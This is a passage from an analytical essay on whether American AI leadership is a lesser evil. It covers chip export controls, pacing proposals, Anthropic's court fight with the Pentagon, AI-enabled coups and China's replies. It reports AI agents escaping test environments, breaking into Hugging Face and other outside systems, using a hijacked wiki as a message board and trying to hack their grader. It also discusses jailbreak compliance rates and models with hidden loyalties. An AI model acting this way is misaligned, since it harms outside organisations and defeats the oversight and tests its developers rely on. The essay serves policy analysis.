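Anthropic could take the three-month figure as confirmation of its warning, because Washington has not adopted its policies in full. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use of chips, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. In November, as Mowshowitz notes, Amodei was still asking Congress for three bills on chips. Enforcement was also a problem. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed the Commerce Department for delays in restricting Megaspeed, a customer of Nvidia, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Calls Out Commerce Over Megaspeed Scandal as Nvidia Faces Congressional Scrutiny*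 (2026).

A sceptic would argue from the same figure that if Chinese companies can stay within a few months of the frontier on roughly a tenth of the compute, extra compute may produce a lead less reliably than Anthropic assumes, and stricter controls might achieve little. The 12-to-24-month lead is still a hope about what the policy would produce, and the obvious way to test it is to enforce the controls properly and see whether the gap widens.

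### Repression and safety in the two countries

Anthropic's evidence about Xinjiang is strong, but it supports the case for a lead less than it might seem to. Chinese security agencies built their surveillance system there with tools much weaker than today's frontier models, which shows that the Chinese Communist Party is willing to use AI for persecution and can do so without the best AI. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches the best American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. An American lead would therefore delay the use of those capabilities against a dissident in Xinjiang by a year or two. A lead would help more against hacking and new weapons, because a year's warning gives other countries time to prepare defences.

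The paper has better measurements for its claim that American developers are more careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed testing whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreaking technique to try to get around models' safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was much less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction. Chinese labs also often release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

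According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot has since removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That is a sensible safeguard for an open-weight model, since teaching a model something it never learned is usually harder than training it to stop refusing. But the model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 per cent.

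American companies, meanwhile, had failures of a different kind, in which their own AI models broke into other organisations' systems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions.

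The jailbreaking results still hold despite these incidents. Jailbreaking tests measure whether a model will help a malicious user, and American models are clearly safer by that measure. In the break-ins, models did harm that nobody had asked for, and there is much less evidence that American companies are better at preventing that. Their models may have had more opportunities to go wrong, because they are more capable and more of them run as agents. The companies also disclosed what happened, whereas a Chinese lab that publishes no safety results might have had similar incidents without telling anyone.

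Still, the record does not support Amodei's description of the two sides in September. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he predicted that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". His main example of such a risk in the same essay was the attack on Hugging Face.

### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In January 2026, Amodei still considered it basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, contrasts this view with Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress.

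Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also thought that extra time had become more useful. He compared learning about alignment from the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thought researchers could learn plenty from current models. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

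His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outside experts ongoing access like that of employees, so they could examine training as well as finished models, check that the company was keeping its promises and report incidents. Some banks already have government supervisors working on site. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) it announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Puel calls the unilateral measures modest, and evaluators indeed have no power to slow down a company they find is moving too fast. They matter to the plan mainly because they let competitors check on one another.

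Amodei then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The United States would continue to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China throughout.

According to Bauschard's summary, the plan also lets companies in democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing more could let those projects pull ahead. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about how serious a Chinese lead would be. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won.

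If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the time the Americans gain before losing their lead cannot exceed the lead itself, however gradually they slow down. Suppose American companies have a three-month lead and halve their speed, while Chinese companies continue at the old pace. The Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, so the two sides are level after six months. In that time the Americans have made three months' progress, which means they have gained three months for safety work. Amodei wants a year or two, which is far more than a three-month lead would allow but almost exactly what the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic had called for in May would allow. He can support both a slowdown at home and tighter controls on China because the controls are supposed to create the lead that the slowdown uses up.

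The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. But Anthropic itself argues that Chinese companies keep up partly by distilling American models. If so, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and democracies could slow down by more than the length of their lead without falling behind.

The bigger difficulty is that the rule makes caution depend on how far behind China is, when the need for caution depends on how dangerous the systems are. If American developers needed two years to make a system safe but had a lead of three months, the rule would let them wait only three months. Waiting longer might still be right, if the extra risk of losing control were worse than the risk of a Chinese lead, but the rule excludes that option in advance. Amodei does allow one exception, writing in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that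 nobody could build AI safely. That exception wouldn't cover a developer that believed safe AI was possible but didn't have enough time to build it.

Bauschard also argues that the essay contradicts itself: Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This is not quite fair, because Amodei mentions the alignment risks of the Chinese projects first, and raises military domination only in case they avoid those risks. But if Chinese developers are likely to lose control of their systems, Beijing has as much reason as Washington to slow down, and a deal between them should be easier to reach than the rest of Amodei's argument implies.

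In his second essay, in November, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He still thought a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Mowshowitz, he answered the worry about China by saying that the United States had other ways to restrain it, had to balance that worry against safety, and was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Balancing the two risks is a looser standard than a fixed limit, and closer to what the lesser-evil argument requires.

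### Objections from hawks and doves

Some critics oppose any slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had been posting that week about the importance of winning. The objection has some force when the country slowing down has a three-month lead, particularly if it underestimates its rival.

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, answers it by measuring the lead in compute. The United States is only a few months ahead in models, but it has about nine times as much compute as China. The leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast, since doubling compute less than doubles the speed of research. American companies could therefore match the pace of Chinese research with a fraction of their compute and spend the rest on safety, security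 and serving customers. If China put half of its compute into research and an American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China.

Parrack adds that pacing might lose no time at all, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Slower progress would also give labs time to secure their models, which China could otherwise steal, erasing the lead overnight. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by only 1 or 2 per cent, compared with America's tenfold advantage in compute. Both answers depend on export controls continuing to work. If they failed, a country that had given up its lead in models would have little advantage left.

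Other critics object to the controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while seeking to hold China back and widen the American lead. Beijing's official response was harsher. A government that expects to be permanently behind has little reason to help its rival use a lead safely, and may fear that any slowdown would lock in its disadvantage.

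Anthropic takes the opposite view, that engagement is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, because Beijing then has more reason to want a deal. The company has no AI agreement to cite as evidence, only reasoning about leverage. The atomic precedent is discouraging, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly when it made its offer in 1946 and still failed to get an agreement.

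Events in the autumn of 2026 fit neither view well. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, with chip controls kept off the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By November, according to Amodei, the White House had taken steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China. The American lead was small and the export controls were still in force, so this much cooperation required neither a large lead nor an end to the controls. However, a hotline requires very little of each side, and an agreement to limit AI development would be much harder to reach. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments use their September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research, steps that would at least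 prepare for such an agreement.

Coordination inside the United States faces a legal obstacle too. Altman and Elon Musk had quickly backed Amodei's call, and on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers consider the leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement between competitors. The complaint has some logic, because when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money and the companies can save on research. But several executives can publicly favour the same policy without having agreed to anything.

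A slowdown would also tend to preserve the companies' current positions, which would benefit whichever was ahead. Karpf (2026), who objects to the industry policing itself at all, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning at the time. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without some form of legal protection, each American company that wants to stay ahead can slow down only by the length of its lead over the other American companies, which is probably even shorter than the country's lead over China.

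## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and whether democracies restrain their own use of AI

The third premise of the lesser-evil argument is a prediction about how governments would behave if they had very powerful AI. Most of Anthropic's evidence for it concerns China, but the company's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, produced some evidence about the United States. The dispute was over autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, two uses of AI that Amodei wants democracies to limit by law.

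### The contract terms and the ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which no person makes the decision to kill. They gave foreigners no similar protection from surveillance.

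Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these written restrictions, because it could not see how the department used Claude and could not alter or switch off a model it had already delivered.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

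Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

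Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) began by affirming "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". He objected to two of the things the government might do in the name of the lesser-evil argument, not to the argument itself.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

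### Two courts disagree

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the government used | A 2010 law on sabotage of military computer systems | A 2018 law on the security of government supply chains |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
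| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The whole official rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who called the company a growing risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's conduct suggested that it did not really fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

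The judges in Washington instead considered whether Hegseth had stayed within the powers the 2018 law gave him. In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the vendor, could justify the label.

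The two courts disagreed mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it acts on distrust. Lin pointed out that the department tests each new version of Claude before using it and had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden change. The majority in Washington was more willing to leave that judgement to the department.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full appeals court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

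### Should the government or the company decide?

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a good argument, and particularly awkward for Anthropic, which wants democracies to lead in AI because voters can hold their governments to account. Voters have no such power over Amodei. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations to support, another company might refuse to help defend an ally because it had customers on the other side.

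The department also worried that it would have to ask Anthropic for permission during an attack, which no military would want to do. Michael stated that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to allow exceptions to a restriction if officials called the company for permission in real time. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its senior fellow Joel Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

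But refusing to sell something is different from controlling what the buyer does. The department could buy from someone else, and OpenAI announced a deal with it around the time of the sanctions. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. Lin agreed that the department could choose its own vendors and end its contracts with Anthropic. The principle that elected governments make military decisions therefore justifies dropping Anthropic, but not forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

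The dispute can also be read in light of how little "lawful" rules out. When the two sides were negotiating, no American statute banned autonomous weapons. A department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department had written it and could rewrite it. Agencies could also buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Such records used to be of limited use because somebody had to read them. An AI system could combine them with other data to profile every adult in the country, and much of that might be legal.

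On this reading, Anthropic's terms mattered because the law had left a gap. But they filled it badly, because Anthropic could not detect violations, and the terms restrained nobody once another company agreed to supply the department without them. Critics of the Pentagon and critics of Anthropic both have good reason to want Congress to decide what the military may do with AI. Elected representatives would then set the limits, which would apply whichever company won the contract.

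### What Anthropic could do that a Chinese company could not

Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the military, sued the government and won at least part of its case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Newspapers reported the negotiations as they happened. Congress had written both supply-chain laws and required Hegseth to notify its committees, and it could narrow his powers at any time.

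For comparison, in October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which was expected to raise about $37 billion, and Ma largely disappeared from public view for months. The regulators may have had sound reasons to worry about Ant's lending, but Ma had no independent court in which to argue that they were punishing him for the speech.

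Much of the comparative case for democratic leadership rests on this difference. The American executive's behaviour in the dispute does little to support that case, because a president tried to exclude a company from all federal work and a judge found that the motive was to punish criticism. If the United States is the safer country to have powerful AI, that is largely because other people could successfully challenge the president. According to Lin, the government had complied with her preliminary injunction for more than five months, and without it Anthropic stood to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

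The challenge was also limited, because neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Lin protected Anthropic's right to object to those uses but did not prohibit them. The appeals court was most deferential on military matters. When it refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it contrasted the financial risk to one company with having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict". Judges have good reason to be cautious in wartime, but defenders of the lesser-evil argument describe a contest with China that could last for decades, and a government could cite it to ask for similar deference throughout.

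### AI-enabled coups

So far, the courts and Congress have been able to restrain the government because officials and soldiers generally obey the law. AI could weaken that restraint. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought worry that AI will free leaders from depending on people who might disobey. Anthropic makes a similar argument about China, but Davidson and his colleagues apply it to democracies too. Until now, a coup has needed people to drive the tanks, arrest the judges and keep the power stations running.

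In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but many soldiers were reluctant to use force. Legislators got into the building and voted the decree down within hours. If robots that obeyed only the president had surrounded the assembly, the vote might never have taken place.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for cooperation.

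- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He might do this openly, presenting it as a way to make the armed forces more efficient and responsive to the chain of command.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model. The system would behave normally in tests and in ordinary use, but serve its hidden master when the opportunity came. If such a model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
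- A few people at a leading company or in government could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else. They could use the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers without having to persuade any human experts to join them.

A democracy has more to lose from these changes than an autocracy does. Its elections and courts work partly because a president who ignored them could not count on being obeyed.

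The argument supports both sides of the Pentagon dispute. Amodei's resistance to autonomous weapons looks wiser, since they could replace the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. But Michael's memorandum had warned that a company's model could be a black box with hidden biases or backdoors, and secret loyalties are that kind of danger. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had built one or intended to. Still, a government whose army relies on private companies' models has good reason to inspect them closely.

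Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, with independent checks for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to avoid making military AI answerable to a single person, and they want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. The appeals court's reasoning shows how hard the first safeguard could be to keep. A model that refused unlawful orders would sometimes misjudge what was unlawful, and the department might regard any refusal as interference by a vendor. A soldier who disobeys an order can defend the decision at a court martial, but nobody has yet designed an equivalent process that both an AI system's maker and its commander would trust.

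There are reasons to doubt that any of this is close. Robots cannot yet replace most soldiers or police officers, and armed forces adopt new technology slowly. If several companies have similarly capable systems, defenders could use one to uncover a plot. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so estimates of its likelihood rest on reasoning rather than past cases.

That last defence, however, depends on several groups having the capabilities. A strategy that aims for a commanding national lead, especially through one government project, would tend to concentrate them. Katzke and Futerman therefore fear that a race against authoritarian rule could lead to authoritarian rule at home.

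### How democratic is the United States?

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes one of the most widely used measures of democracy. Its *Democracy Report 2026* classes the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. Electoral democracy is the second of V-Dem's four categories and means that a country has free multiparty elections but weaker checks on its government. The US score on the institute's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 per cent in a year, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179. The report covers events up to the end of 2025, so the dispute with Anthropic did not affect the result.

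The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines two scores. Call the score for elections, which also reflects freedom of speech and association, *E*, and the score for individual rights and for the power of courts and legislatures to check the executive, *R*. After rescaling *E*, V-Dem calculates

index = 0.25*E* + 0.25*R* + 0.5(*E* × *R*).

Multiplying the two scores makes good elections count for less when nobody can check the winner. Suppose a country has a rescaled *E* of 0.8, and *R* falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The index falls by about a quarter, from 0.785 to 0.59, although the elections have not changed. The American decline broadly fit this pattern. V-Dem found the worst damage in Congress's checks on the president, while its ratings of the elections held steady.

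The main criticism of V-Dem is that much of its data is expert opinion. Several experts on each country answer questions such as how far the government respects court rulings, and a statistical model adjusts for the fact that some are stricter than others. But if experts everywhere become more pessimistic at once, perhaps because they read the same alarming news, the model may show a decline that hasn't happened. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, instead used measures that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade.

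V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested for growing pessimism among their experts and found little sign of it. They also argued that objective measures miss much of what modern leaders do to weaken democracy. Their reply is stronger for the United States than for the world. A count of lost elections would miss a president sidelining Congress or punishing a critic between elections, and Lin's ruling documents one such punishment without relying on a survey. Still, one year's change in expert ratings is weak evidence about the next twenty years, and the direction of the fall is more certain than its exact size.

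The decline has narrowed the gap between the United States and China, but at its new score the United States is still far more democratic. V-Dem places China in its lowest category, closed autocracy.

### Comparing likely conduct over time

A lead in AI could give a country power for decades, so anyone making the lesser-evil argument has to compare how the two systems would probably behave over that whole period, not just whether they are democratic or authoritarian today. The people who would have to live with American leadership need to know what the United States would do with it in 2035 or 2045, including under a president who wanted to escape the courts.

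In a simple model, let *u* be the chance that the leading democracy loses its checks while it holds the power, and *v* the chance that the authoritarian country gains some. Suppose that a government without checks would do the same harm in either country. The expected advantage of democratic leadership is then (1 − *u* − *v*) times the difference in harm between a government without checks and one with them.

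If *u* is 20 per cent and *v* is 5 per cent, 75 per cent of the advantage remains. Democratic leadership stays better as long as the two chances add up to less than 100 per cent, so a critic cannot refute the premise merely by pointing to American decline. But if *u* were 60 per cent and *v* stayed the same, only 35 per cent of the advantage would remain, and a dangerous race would be much harder to defend as a lesser evil.

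Both chances depend on how countries pursue the lead. Emergency powers, secrecy and a single national project would probably raise *u*. Laws like the ones Amodei has proposed would lower it, if Congress passed them and presidents obeyed them. AI that helps an autocrat suppress dissent would lower *v*, which strengthens the case for keeping it from Beijing. Assuming equal harm may also be too generous to the United States, because an unchecked government that led the world in AI could do more harm than one that was catching up.

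The defender's best reply is that an imperfect democracy is easier to correct than an autocracy. The philosopher Karl Popper thought the important political question was how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than how to find good ones. By that standard, Americans do not need to trust Trump or Hegseth with AI. The Constitution limits Trump to two terms, and a new secretary could quickly withdraw Anthropic's designation. China's leaders abandoned their own two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Chinese voters had no way to object. Aschenbrenner similarly prefers a democratic winner because it could notice its mistakes.

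This reply is persuasive about most abuses, including the sanctions on Anthropic, but weaker for abuses that make leaders harder to remove. Voters can elect a government that reverses a bad contract, but they could not remove a president whose AI-run army would ignore the election result. An American lead would remain correctable only if Congress and the courts restricted such uses of AI before any president could defy them.

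## China's answer

In most versions of the lesser-evil argument, China is the greater evil. Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars responded to the argument in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay on the 12th calling for slower AI development and continued limits on China's access to chips. Some attacked his motives, while others made stronger objections to his reasoning.

### Who replied

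The Foreign Ministry responded on Monday 14 September, when a reporter asked about the essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, urged all parties to work together on AI and warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The remarks quoted in the story do not address Amodei's central claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the rest of the world.

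The commerce ministry was harsher. Stan reports that it treated the essay as more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony", in comments carried by the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper. But the ministry may have been replying to the US government more than to Amodei. In the Associated Press story, it complains of an American "monopoly of the AI industry" while answering the FBI and two other US agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of maliciously distilling American models. The ministry called that accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

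Chinese security officials share some of Amodei's worries about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But in an essay published the day after Amodei's, a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, as BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports.

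The Global Times went further than the Foreign Ministry. Its editorial described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The paper's editorials are not government policy but rarely stray far from it. The Global Times also ran a long news report, which People's Daily Online reprinted as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The report counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and highlighted Amodei's prediction that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

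Three named experts spoke to the paper for that report. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who leads research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, focused on how such warnings benefit AI companies in general. Liu argued that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which makes it more important to policymakers, keeps competitors out and raises its valuation. Sun Chenghao, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua, has similarly worried about talk of AI safety becoming geopolitical.

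That all three experts criticised Amodei is weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think as a group. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) describes how the authorities have kept strict controls on the media, universities and online speech even as personal freedoms expanded, and how the constitution rules out any challenge to the Party's monopoly on power. A Chinese professor who thought an American lead would be safer for the world could hardly say so to the Global Times. The newspaper could quote the BBC, The Atlantic and the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya against Amodei because Americans and Europeans are free to attack a leading American company in public. China's limits on speech don't show that Xiang, Xiao or Liu was insincere, and they have no bearing on whether the three experts' arguments are sound.

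### The alternative China offers

China had been promoting its own approach for three years. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. It calls for keeping AI under human control, testing systems according to their risk and giving developing countries a larger voice, with the United Nations at the centre. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back. That description fits the entente Amodei proposed a year later quite well.

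An action plan followed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI through data centres, open-source software, shared standards and training for poorer countries, and only one is about safety. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city.

A year later, on 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That is equivalent to about one in seven UN members. Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement* (2026) reports that Russia was among them. The next day Xi opened that year's conference by calling for a "symphony of global cooperation", quoted by Ng and Chan (2026) in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. Signing such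 an agreement usually commits a government to little until enough signatories ratify it, so the signatures are better evidence of support for the idea than of any power to make rules.

The most important principle in the Chinese proposals is that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. "Social system" includes whether a country is a democracy or a one-party state. If Beijing is right, the third premise of the lesser-evil argument is irrelevant, because a government's treatment of its own citizens does not affect its right to develop and use AI.

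The principle of equal rights for states has respectable roots. The UN Charter is based on the sovereign equality of its members, and many countries value that equality because stronger countries once ruled them, claiming to be more civilised. Bequelin traces China's own attitude to AI partly to the role of science in rescuing the country from foreign aggression. But equal rights for states can conflict with equal rights for persons.

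| Question | Equal rights for states | Equal rights for persons |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the right to develop and use AI? | Each country, acting through its government | Each human being |
| Does it matter whether citizens chose the government? | No | Yes, because otherwise it may not speak for them |
| How much do India and Tuvalu count? | The same | India counts for far more |
| Can foreigners object when a government uses AI against its own people? | Only in a limited way, since it is an internal matter | Yes |

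Under the Chinese principle, a Uyghur in Xinjiang and the officials who watch him belong to the same rights-holder, China, and the officials exercise its right. He benefits if the principle stops a foreign power from dominating China, but it doesn't protect him from Beijing. Amodei takes the Uyghur's rights against his own government seriously, but his argument gives the Uyghur no say over how the United States would use its lead.

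Equal rights for states also don't settle what other countries owe China. A right to develop AI might mean only that nobody may interfere, so Americans would do no wrong by keeping their chips at home. Or it might mean that others must supply what a country needs to develop AI. Export controls as such violate China's rights only if there is a duty to supply, and China's government, like most others, does not accept that duty for its own strategic goods.

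### Hypocrisy

The complaints about Amodei, and about American policy generally, come down to four charges: hypocrisy, self-interest, inconsistency and lack of authority over others.

The security official's remark about "certain nations" and the commerce ministry's remark about distillation both imply that Americans are being hypocritical. On this view, Americans accuse China of wanting to dominate AI while trying to dominate it themselves, and they treat distillation, a common industry technique, as theft when Chinese companies use it.

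If it is dangerous for one government to control the best AI, Chinese control would be dangerous even if the United States wanted that control for itself. But the lesser-evil argument compares how the two governments behave, so evidence of American misconduct is relevant to it, whether or not a Chinese official raises it. One example is Judge Lin's finding that the US government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

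China is open to the same charge. Its 2023 initiative opposes using technological monopolies and coercion to disrupt supply chains, yet in 2025 Beijing answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products. The controls reduced supplies to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing could call this self-defence against American pressure, much as Washington defends its own chip controls.

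### Self-interest

Xiao's point about Chinese competition is largely correct as a description. Amodei's policies would help Anthropic, whose rivals include cheap open-source models. The Associated Press has noted that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for possible stock market listings that could value each company at hundreds of billions of dollars. Palihapitiya, who has no obvious reason to side with Beijing, also accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

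None of this refutes the argument, any more than Altman's interests refuted his, because a warning can be both profitable and true. A better test is whether Amodei would recommend anything that cost him money, and the evidence is mixed. A legal limit on the pace of AI development would restrict Anthropic too, but it would also tend to protect a company that was already ahead.

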